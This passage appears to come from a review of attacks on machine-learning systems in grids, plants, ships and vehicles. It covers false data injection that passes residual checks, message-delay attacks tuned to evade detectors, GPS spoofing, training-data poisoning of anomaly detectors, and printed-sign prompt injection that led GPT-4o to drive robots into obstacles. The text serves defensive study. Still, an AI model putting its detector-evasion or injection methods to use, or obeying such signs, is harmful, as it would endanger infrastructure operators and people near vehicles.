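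Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, credit Liu, Ning and Reiter with formalising the attack that defeats this check, known as false data injection. The attacker chooses an error c to add to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings:

z + a = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings the meters would give if the state really were x + c. The estimate moves by c, and the residuals stay the same:

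(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Two meters that measure the same quantity are enough to show the effect. H is then a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Suppose the true value is 10 and there is no noise. The last row of the table adds a third meter.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (no attack) | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 12 and 12 (both raised by 2) | 12 | 0 and 0 |
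| 12 and 10 (one raised by 2) | 11 | +1 and −1 |
| 12, 12 and 10 (two of three raised by 2) | 11.33 | +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33 |

Raising both meters' readings produces a wrong estimate with no warning, while raising only one produces a smaller error and visible residuals. With the third meter, an attack on two is detectable, but the correct meter has the largest residual. If the operator discards the reading that fits worst, a natural response to a faulty meter, the estimate goes to 12 and the residuals vanish.

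Redundant sensors therefore help most when the attacker cannot reach all of them at once. Three meters that report through one poorly protected gateway add little security, however accurate they are. An attacker who cannot alter a particular reading must choose c so that Hc is zero at that meter. If the protected readings alone are enough to determine the whole state, the only remaining choice is c = 0, which means no attack. Protecting that many readings could be expensive. One test grid used by Hoque and colleagues has 72 readings and 27 unknowns, so the operator would have to protect at least 27 readings, more than a third of the total.

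Real estimators use nonlinear equations, but an attacker who knows the equations can still keep falsified readings consistent with them. On a simulated 14-node grid, Hoque and colleagues shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without setting off either standard check. The overall measure of error averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack. The same method worked on a simulated 118-node grid.

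However, the attacker needs to know the grid's layout well. An attack designed with the simplified equations escaped the full estimator's check only as the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50 to 100%. Attackers with partial knowledge were the most likely to be detected, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other. Operators therefore have good reason to guard network diagrams and grid models, which intruders are already known to collect from industrial sites. Any forecasting or control model that uses the estimate will also inherit the error, and the residuals will not reveal it.

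### Slow changes that a forecast absorbs

A single set of consistent false readings can pass every residual check, but comparing it with earlier readings may still reveal the attack. One method uses a forecasting model to predict the next estimated state from the recent trend, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors accumulate. It easily catches a sudden shift. But if the attacker moves the estimate slowly enough, the false movement becomes part of the recent trend and the forecast follows it.

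Hoque and colleagues compared this forecast test with a check on how the parts of the state vary together. Changes in customer demand tend to move the voltage angles in a limited number of patterns, which software can learn from normal data. The check measures how far the current estimate lies from those patterns. The table shows the share of 50 simulated attacks each method detected.

| False shift per step | Forecast test, 14 nodes | Pattern check, 14 nodes | Forecast test, 118 nodes | Pattern check, 118 nodes |
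|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The pattern check was clearly better against slow attacks, but on the larger grid it missed about half of the slowest ones. An attacker could also try to stay within the normal patterns by coordinating changes at several nodes.

The researchers set both methods to raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal runs. Each run on the larger grid lasted 40 steps, so a 5% rate means one false alarm every 800 steps, or about every 13 hours if an operator ran the estimator once a minute. The pattern check raised false alarms in only 1.1% of runs on that grid, or about one every two and a half days on the same schedule. These figures come from simulated demand, and real demand may be less regular.

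### Training grid detectors on attacks

Researchers have also trained models to recognise false data injection from examples. Hoque and colleagues used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the simplified 14-node grid. They let an attacker search for physically consistent injections that the model would classify as normal. When some power lines had no meters, the attacker reduced the model's recall to 0.26.

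The researchers next tried adversarial training, which means adding examples of successful attacks to the training data. This doubled recall under attack to 0.53, though the detector still missed almost half of the attacks. The average F1 score on ordinary data fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84.

They tested randomised smoothing on a separate set of recordings from a physical testbed. In this method, the detector classifies many copies of its input, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who could query the detector and edit its physical inputs, smoothing increased the average F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. But the detector also raised an alarm in 9.1% of normal half-second windows. That is about 11 false alarms a minute unless the software groups them, a rate few control rooms would tolerate. This attacker did not have to obey the physics of the grid, so a real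 intruder making changes of the same size would probably lower the scores less.

Even without an attacker, the scores depend on how researchers split the data. When Hoque and colleagues shuffled the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets, the average F1 was 0.96. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, as in a real deployment, it fell to 0.88.

A monitor that reads only the headers of network messages does not receive falsified sensor readings, which are in the message body, and better training cannot recover them. On real traffic from substation control systems, such a monitor caught 98% of the periods in which an attacker blocked reports but only 11% of those in which an attacker changed values.

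### Delaying messages in a liquid-mixing plant

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, delayed messages without changing the values they carried. Their testbed, which sits behind a commercial firewall, uses a Siemens S7-1200 PLC to mix liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank. A late sensor message gives the PLC an outdated reading of the tank, and a late command keeps a valve open too long. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes another timing attack and notes that the attacker doesn't need to be able to change the values that field devices report.

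The attacker consisted of two models that learned by trial and error. One decided when to attack and how long the delays should be, and the other chose which messages to delay. Both were rewarded for disturbing the process and avoiding detection. The researchers trained them in a simulation before using them on the physical testbed. A cautious strategy, called Low & Slow, favored a lower risk of detection over greater damage, while an aggressive one, called Smash & Grab, favored greater damage.

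The researchers tested five neural detectors: DenseNet, CNN, ResNet, LSTM and Transformer models. When an attacker delayed messages at random, their recall ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. The table shows their recall against the cautious strategy, before and after adversarial training.

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall before adversarial training | Recall after it |
|---|---|---|
| None (black-box) | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
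| Partial (grey-box) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Full (white-box) | 0.001 or less | 0.05 to 0.07 |

Across both strategies, Pasikhani and colleagues report that black-box attackers reduced recall by 17 to 28%, grey-box attackers by 29 to 69% and white-box attackers by up to 99.95%. These losses are relative, so a fall from 0.844 to 0.698 counts as 17%. Their detailed results include a 30% black-box loss for ResNet, slightly outside the stated range. The 69% figure may be a misprint, since the F1 score printed beside it implies a recall of about 0.59 instead of 0.29. Correcting it would hardly change the range, because the next-highest grey-box loss is 68%.

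The losses compare a trained attacker with one that delayed messages at random, so they do not measure the effect of disguising one particular attack. The black-box figures may also make the detectors look better than they were. Precision fell to about 0.51, so roughly half of the alarms were false. If attacks made up half of the test data, random alarms would have been right about as often.

The grey-box attacker is probably the most useful guide to a real threat. It knew the general types of detector in use, had data from a similar process, and in some tests could see whether an alarm had gone off. A patient intruder could plausibly learn this much, whereas a white-box attacker would normally have to steal the model first.

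The physical damage was modest. The cautious strategy caused errors of about 3% in the quantities the PLC was supposed to maintain, compared with 9% for the aggressive one. A 3% error could spoil a batch in a pharmaceutical plant, but that is much less serious than an explosion or an overflow. The cautious strategy also made the valves and pumps operate 7.9% more often, so a valve that normally lasts ten years would last about 9.3. The researchers expect the method to work less well in fast motion control and safety systems, where a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

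Adversarial training helped most against the grey-box attacker. Against the black-box attacker, it mainly reduced false alarms, as precision rose to about 0.60 while recall hardly changed. Against the white-box attacker, it made little practical difference, because the detectors still missed more than 90% of the attacks. Malikussaid and Sutiyo also report that repeated rounds of attack and retraining improved detection of new attacks on SWaT and a model of a chemical plant.

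Pasikhani and colleagues then tried several defences together. Averaging the scores of three detectors gave a recall of 0.33 across the different kinds of attack. Adjusting the alarm thresholds to recent conditions raised it to 0.37, and filtering noise from the inputs raised it to 0.39. The best combination, which added adversarial training and a detector that learned by trial and error, reached 0.52. The comparison does not include false-alarm rates, so it is hard to say whether that combination would be practical for an operator.

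The experiment did not test detectors built on physical invariants. The researchers suggest that PLCs could enforce simple limits on how far the process may lag behind a command. These limits would be inexpensive and easy to understand. In a mixing plant, software could also compare how long each valve was open with the volume that reached the tank. This might expose the delays, unless the check had to tolerate 3% errors in normal operation.

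## Deceiving navigation and perception in vehicles, ships and robots

An intruder usually has to get into a plant's network to falsify its sensor readings. Vehicles are more exposed because their sensors pick up radio waves and light from their surroundings. Anyone close enough with a transmitter, a laser or a printed sign may be able to change what those sensors measure without breaking into a computer.

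### How vehicles sense their position and surroundings

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the American version of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate how far away the satellite is:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver has to find b and its own three coordinates, so it needs at least four satellites. A signal that arrives one microsecond late adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

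Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in noise so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make it calculate a wrong one. A receiver with more than four satellites in view can check whether its measured distances to them agree, but a spoofer can imitate every satellite as it would appear from some other place, so that the distances still agree. Consistent false data passes a power grid's residual check in much the same way. Software that loses its position can switch to a fallback, but an autopilot that receives a false position 200 metres west of the ship will steer the ship 200 metres too far east.

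Ships also broadcast their identity, position, course, speed and voyage details through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), as Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, so spoofing the receiver also falsifies the broadcast. AIS does not authenticate messages, so someone with a transmitter can also report a ship that does not exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes a tanker with no track record whose signal showed it sailing past a US blockade. A model that forecasts traffic will count such a ship unless other data contradict the signal.

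A vehicle's perception model detects lanes, people and obstacles in camera images. An attacker can alter the scene with a sticker, a painted pattern or a sign, so that the model misses an object or misidentifies it. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can use a laser to send false reflections, which the model may interpret as an obstacle, or to interfere with the real ones so that the model misses a real obstacle. The vehicle may then brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

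### Interference with aircraft and ships

Much of the recent satellite interference comes from armed conflict. In the Gulf, both sides use jamming and spoofing to protect themselves from drones or to support their own attacks, according to Lloyd's List. The incidents below show that navigation software has to handle unreliable inputs, though none is known to have been an attack on AI.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reported jamming of aircraft rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reported spoofing by 193%. Some of that growth may reflect better reporting, but flight data also show an increase. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives IATA's estimate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Most of the increase came before 2025. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) shows only a slight rise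 from 2024 to 2025, although late reports could still add to it.

The interference has also spread. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in signal loss over Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) describes how interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026. The crew climbed again, changed runway and approach direction, and landed on time, which shows how a backup procedure can limit the harm.

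At sea, interference with satellite navigation was worst after war broke out between the United States and Iran on 28 February 2026. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported more than 600 disruption events around the Strait of Hormuz in a single day in March, citing an advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which warns merchant ships of threats in the region. Ships broadcast positions that placed them at airports, inland and over a nuclear power plant, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*.

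UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British naval office, collects voluntary reports from merchant ships. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) gives three very different figures:

- 618 reports of interference from ships between the start of the year and 27 August
- 24 such reports in the last 30 days of that period
- 26,358 anomalous AIS entries in the last seven days

The reports undercount the problem because many crews never file one. The AIS figure counts entries instead of ships, and ships broadcast often, so one affected vessel could produce many entries. UKMTO (2025) earlier described its method as flagging commercial ships of more than 1,000 gross tons that appeared to move faster than 25 knots. This catches sudden jumps but misses false positions that change at a believable speed.

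In August, UKMTO judged physical attacks a greater concern than interference, which remained below its March peak. By 12 November, JMIC (2026) was reporting increased interference in the Arabian Gulf. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* that jamming targeted up to 1,000 ships a day around Hormuz that month. This is close to the average of 972 a day that Windward, a maritime data company, counted in mid-June 2025.

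GPS interference also affects ships outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January 2026 incident involving seven ships near the Port of Long Beach. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports that 212 of 271 respondents to a survey by Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation had experienced interference. The share among all mariners may be lower, because people who have experienced interference are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

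### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah. Interference with satellite navigation is the likely cause, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

The MSC Antonia's AIS track contained large jumps and at one point placed the ship about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. The article calls this jamming but describes spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that several independent analyses agree on the cause, but the shipping company has not publicly confirmed it.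 The shipping association BIMCO writes only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation appears to have been published.

The AIS track is good evidence that the ship's receiver was producing false positions, but it does not show whether the crew steered by them. A position 80 kilometres inland is obviously wrong, and a careful crew would switch to radar and landmarks. An error of a few hundred metres would be more dangerous, and harder to find in the track afterwards. An investigator would need the ship's voyage recordings and the crew's account to distinguish interference from an ordinary navigational mistake.

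### Arrival forecasts and port schedules

An arrival forecast starts with a ship's distance from port and its speed. A ship 120 nautical miles away and sailing at 12 knots will arrive in 10 hours. If spoofing moves its reported position 30 nautical miles closer to port, a simple forecast gives 7.5 hours. The port may then reserve a berth, a crane and trucks that stand idle for two and a half hours while another ship waits.

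A slow change in the false position is harder to catch than a sudden 30-mile jump, which is easy to reject because no cargo ship could move that fast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the false position moves two miles further ahead of the ship every hour, so the ship appears to sail at 14 knots. After five hours, the ship is really 60 miles from port and needs five more hours, but the forecast uses 50 miles and 14 knots, which gives about 3.6 hours. The apparent speed stays well below 25 knots, so a speed check would not flag it.

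Companies that sell shipping data already have to deal with such errors. In March 2026, interference near the United Arab Emirates made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards Hormuz when they were anchored or sailing elsewhere. The analytics firm Kpler introduced filters for false strait crossings and port calls, as Schuler reported. JMIC (2026) also warned in April that traffic counts based on AIS may miss ships affected by interference. A model that forecasts a port's workload could therefore count ships that are not coming and miss some that are.

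The effect of interference on schedules also depends on how people respond to it. In June 2025 the head of a Greek shipping company said container lines were crossing Hormuz only in daylight because of jamming, according to India Seatrade News. A ship that reaches the strait at dusk then waits until morning, a far longer delay than the position error alone would cause. In October 2025 Qatar suspended maritime navigation nationwide during a period of GPS disruption, gCaptain reported.

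But interference often has little effect on traffic. In August 2026, JMIC noted elevated interference near the Saudi port of Yanbu but no operational impact on traffic flow. In November, it attributed congestion at the region's anchorages mainly to restricted transit. Satellite interference does not explain every shipping delay in the Gulf, and none of these reports measures how much it worsened a particular model's forecasts.

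### Attacks on cameras and lidar

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have deceived perception models with dirt-like patterns on roads, 3D-printed objects and lasers that inject false lidar points. Tiny changes to an image often fail to deceive a model once real lighting and sensor noise are added, and a printed patch may work only from certain angles and distances. Combining sensors does not fully protect a system. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) notes that attacks have succeeded against systems that do so.

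Some newer robots choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Such a model can read, so it may follow instructions printed on a sign. This is prompt injection through a camera, and it relies on the same weakness as instructions hidden in documents.

Burbano and colleagues designed their signs by having a second language model propose short phrases, try them on the target and use the results to propose better ones. An optimiser then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most images. The attacker knew the target model's task and its operator's instructions and could query the model in advance, but did not need access to its internals.

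The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe rooftop for an emergency landing, a car had to choose a manoeuvre, and a drone had to find a particular police car. The researchers digitally added the signs to images they had not used to design them. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on these images.

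| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The InternVL results overstate the sign's effect unless they are compared with the results without a sign. In the driving task, the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points.

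The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. In the rooftop task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 73%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the driving task, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the model follows.

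The researchers then printed signs and tested them indoors with a small robotic car. A second robot blocked the car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the second robot, and 93% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. The researchers varied the lighting and positions. They scored the models' answers to photographs, so these percentages measure bad decisions, not collisions. In a separate simulation of complete flights, a sign diverted a drone to the dangerous rooftop in 92% of runs, while without the sign it always chose the safe one.

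In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the robot in its path and mentioned the risk of collision, but took the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on, so better object recognition would not have fixed the problem. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its superior reading of text, which suggests that newer, more capable models will not necessarily be safer.

These results come from laboratory tests of two older, general-purpose models. The robot was small, and the tests do not show what would happen to a truck at motorway speed with its own emergency braking. A warehouse robot whose perception software does not interpret language would not follow a written command. A separate distance sensor that stops the wheels regardless of what the language model decides would probably have prevented the hallway collision, but it would not help a drone choose between two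 rooftops.

Filtering out all text would also remove useful information. A self-driving vehicle may need to obey a stranger holding up a sign at roadworks, and there is no practical way to authenticate every such person. Burbano and colleagues argue that the robot must instead judge whether an instruction suits its physical situation and mission. This approach is sensible, but GPT-4o made that judgement badly.

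### Choosing a sequence of deceptions

An attacker who wants to stop a self-driving car on a motorway may need more than one false obstacle, because the car may drive around it. Choi and colleagues describe how to plan a series of deceptions against such a car.

They represent the car as a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. Their example has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The car uses different models in different states, so an attacker's chance of success also varies. In each state s, the attacker picks an action a† that the car should take, and succeeds with probability α. If the deception fails, the car behaves as it normally would. The probability of moving from s to a new state s′ is therefore:

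T(s, a†, s′) = α × [1 if a† leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × (normal probability of moving from s to s′)

This makes the attack a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a sequence of choices with uncertain results. The attacker receives a reward for reaching the target state, and a discount factor makes later rewards worth less. Solving the process gives the best deception to attempt in each state.

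A three-state example with invented numbers shows how this works. A car is cruising, slowing or stopped, and the attacker wants it to stop. Left alone, the car keeps cruising, and if it has slowed down it returns to cruising at the next step. While the car is cruising, the attacker can try one of two deceptions:

- fake a large obstacle that makes the car stop at once, with a 20% chance of success
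- fake a minor hazard that makes the car slow down, with an 80% chance

Once the car is slowing, another deception has a 60% chance of making it stop. If that fails, the car returns to cruising and the attacker starts again.

The large obstacle takes an average of 1 / 0.2 = 5 steps. The minor hazard takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 steps to slow the car, plus one step to try to stop it, and 40% of the time the attacker has to repeat the whole process. If E is the average number of steps:

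E = 1.25 + 1 + 0.4E, so E = 2.25 / 0.6 = 3.75

Slowing the car first is therefore better. Suppose engineers improve the sensors the car uses while slowing, so that the last deception works only 30% of the time. The table compares the two plans. The first stop is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step taken to reach it, so a higher value is better for the attacker.

| Chance of stopping a slowing car | Steps, large obstacle | Steps, slowing first | Value, large obstacle | Value, slowing first |
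|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 5 | 7.5 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The best deception while cruising has changed, although the car's cruising sensors are the same. This illustrates the paper's main point, that the best attack in one state depends on weaknesses in others. (One sentence in the paper has the attacker favour the state with the smaller chance of success, which contradicts the formula and is probably a mistake.) The example also shows why strengthening one part of a vehicle can help less than expected. The improvement doubles the length of the attacker's original plan from 3.75 steps to 7.5, but the attacker switches to another plan that takes only 5.

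Choi and colleagues call their paper work in progress, and it contains no field test. They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and the chance of success in each state, which would be hard to measure on a real vehicle. They also assume that a failed deception has no side effects, though a real one might make the car do something neither side expected. The formula treats attempts as independent, but a laser that fails to deceive the lidar because of rain will probably fail again a second later. For now, the method is more useful for finding which transitions an engineer should protect than for predicting how often an attack would succeed.

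### Combined sensors, authenticated signals and inertial backup

Sensor fusion combines several measurements into one estimate and can reject a measurement that disagrees with the rest. It helps only if the sensors do not share a weakness. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia after one of its three GPS units failed, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. The chart display, radars and AIS all showed the same wrong position because they used the faulty unit. Comparing the three units could have exposed the fault, but it would probably not have exposed a spoofer, whose signals can reach all three antennas. Radar measurements of the coastline are a better check because they do not depend on satellites.

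Fusion software also has to tolerate some disagreement between correctly working sensors, which makes a slow attack possible. If the software rejects only differences greater than 100 metres, a spoofer can introduce a 90-metre error. If it uses satellite positions to correct its other estimates, those estimates may gradually follow the false position.

The European satellite system Galileo offers civilian users authenticated signals, which carry a cryptographic signature that a receiver can verify. A spoofer cannot forge a signed message, but it can record the genuine signal and retransmit it slightly late, which changes the distance the receiver calculates. Authentication does not prevent jamming. It also does not protect AIS broadcasts, which the ship itself would have to sign. Even a signed broadcast could still contain a false position if the ship's satellite receiver had been deceived.

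Inertial navigation measures acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle and calculates movement from the last known position. A radio transmitter cannot jam it as it can a satellite receiver, but small errors accumulate. Over short periods, a constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at². With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Such a unit could guide a truck through a brief interruption, but a ship that faces hours of jamming needs other ways to correct its position. Receivers could also use signals from communications satellites and mobile phone masts, as The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* advocates.

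Official advice for ships still relies heavily on people. JMIC recommends that crews in affected areas not depend entirely on electronic navigation or autopilot, and that they check their position by traditional means near coasts or in congested waters. In October 2026 the UK government advised the maritime sector to practise navigating without GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). Harding reports that shipping companies have begun to retrain crews in traditional techniques.

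An uncrewed vehicle needs an automatic response for when its sensors disagree. A slow warehouse robot can reasonably stop, but stopping on a motorway or in a narrow shipping channel can itself cause an accident. If the vehicle is designed to stop, an attacker who can make its sensors disagree can also stop it at will. Designers have to choose a safe response for each place the vehicle operates, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder or holding position away from other ships.

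## Corrupted training and retraining data

Falsified sensor readings distort a model's output only until the readings return to normal. Poisoned training data do more lasting harm, because the errors persist until someone retrains the model on clean data. Anomaly detectors are especially exposed because they treat whatever is in their training set as normal, so an attack recorded there can train the detector to ignore similar attacks.

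### How bad data gets into a training set

Training data rarely come straight from the sensors. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek and colleagues list historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automatic preprocessing among the sources. An error or intrusion at any of these points can affect the model.

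Training data can be corrupted without anyone tampering with the stored records. Suppose an intruder manipulates a pump for three hours in March and nobody notices. The historian stores the readings correctly, and in June an engineer exports the spring's data as an example of normal operation. Data from a known attack can also stay in the training set, for instance if the incident log uses a different time zone from the historian and the engineer deletes the wrong hours. Intruders often stay hidden for a long time. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, by Nijsse and colleagues, cites a Dragos figure that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks in 2025. Ransomware does not normally alter sensor readings, but an intruder who did so for 42 days would contaminate almost half of a quarter's data.

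An intruder who alters old readings in the historian leaves no physical sign, because the pump keeps running and the operators' screens stay correct. A faulty export can do similar damage, for example by merging files from a test bench with files from the plant.

Forecasting models also learn from outside sources. Electricity load forecasters typically train on past load, the time and the weather, according to *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025). That paper studies attackers who change a forecaster's external inputs while it is running, but if a utility archives false weather data and later trains on it, the model will learn from the same values. Attackers can also target past load data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes attacks that raise a random share of the stored load values,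 which makes the forecaster overestimate demand. If an attacker raised 20% of the values by 30%, the average would rise by 6%, and the utility might pay for generation it didn't need.

Automatic retraining makes poisoning even easier. Some detectors retrain regularly on recent readings to counter model drift, so an attacker who can influence a sensor does not need access to the historian or the training server. The plant's software delivers the false data to the model.

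### A threshold that moves with its training data

A very simple detector shows what contamination does. It raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the mean of its training data plus three standard deviations. Normal readings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 53. If a share p of the training set consists of readings of 60, then:

threshold = 50 + 10p + 3 × √((1 − p)(1 + 100p))

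| Share of readings of 60 | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Is a reading of 60 flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 1.00 | 53.0 | Yes |
| 1% | 50.1 | 1.41 | 54.3 | Yes |
| 5% | 50.5 | 2.39 | 57.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 51.0 | 3.15 | 60.4 | No |

The bad readings weaken the detector mainly by increasing the standard deviation. When they make up 10% of the data, they raise the mean by only 1 but more than triple the standard deviation. Even at 1%, the detector no longer flags a reading of 54.

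The detector accepts a reading of 60 once falsified readings make up about 9.1% of its training set. In a year of data that is 33 days, which is a lot to falsify without anyone noticing. If an engineer trained the same detector on a single month of data, the attacker would need to falsify less than three days.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated water-plant data

Ozbek and colleagues tested contamination on real detectors in August 2026. They used recordings from the SWaT water treatment plant. The data contain 449,919 snapshots of 44 sensors and devices, and 12.14% of the snapshots come from periods of attack. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal snapshots and contaminated the training set in three ways:

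- Random injection added randomly chosen attack snapshots as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack snapshots closest to the average normal one.
- Feature noise added small random errors to some normal snapshots, typically about 15% of each sensor's usual variation.

The contamination budgets were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. Because injection adds data to the set, a 10% budget amounts to about 9.1% of the final data. The researchers repeated each test with three random seeds. They set each alarm threshold on separate clean data with labelled attacks, then measured performance on a clean test set.

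The table shows each detector's performance without contamination and its largest loss of F1 in any of the 12 contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Attacks missed when clean | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive snapshots | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around a snapshot compared with its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
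| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to nearby snapshots | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one snapshot | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training snapshot | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
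| Histogram method | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based method | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a snapshot | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed estimate of the centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at a budget of 1% was enough to overturn the ranking of the detectors. The LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell from an F1 of 0.88 to 0.44, the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40, nearest neighbours from 0.85 to 0.34 and the angle-based detector from 0.87 to 0.31. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%. Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low budgets but severely degraded the three neighbour-based methods at 10%. Feature noise had little effect, which is unsurprising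 for such small errors.

In their worst conditions, the three neighbour-based methods scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a detector that flagged every snapshot, which would score 0.22 in this test.

The one-sensor example helps to explain why these methods fail first. If 100 of 10,000 training readings are 60, the threshold based on the mean rises only to 54.3 and still catches a new reading of 60, because it also depends on the other 9,900 readings. A nearest-neighbour detector ignores almost all of those and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading. For a reading of 60, that distance was nearly 7 units before contamination. It is now zero, so the attack looks normal. Five bad readings would have been enough, however much clean data the engineer had. PCA instead summarises how all the sensors vary together across the whole training set, and a small number of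 random attack snapshots barely changes that summary.

The LSTM autoencoder does not compare neighbours, but it is flexible enough to learn a small group of unusual sequences as well as the normal ones. That probably explains its early fall, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Contamination did not reduce isolation forest's performance, but the detector missed 42% of attacks even without it. PCA and the one-class SVM offered a better compromise between stability and detection performance. In its worst condition, PCA had an F1 of about 0.77, which was still higher than isolation forest's F1 with clean training data. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the LSTM autoencoder.

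The experiment used only one dataset, and it relied on clean, labelled calibration data that defenders may not have in practice. If the same faulty export had also supplied the calibration data, the thresholds would have been wrong too. The researchers also did not design the contamination to do the most harm to each detector. They note that Rubinstein and colleagues had shown that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors, so PCA's small losses here do not prove that it would resist a skilled attacker.

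The test may have exaggerated the damage because, for most detectors, the researchers split the snapshots at random. An injected snapshot and a test snapshot could therefore come from the same attack, perhaps only seconds apart. An attacker who poisons a plant's data before planning the attack would rarely inject data that match the attack so closely, but one who already knows which valve to open could do so.

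### Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep learning

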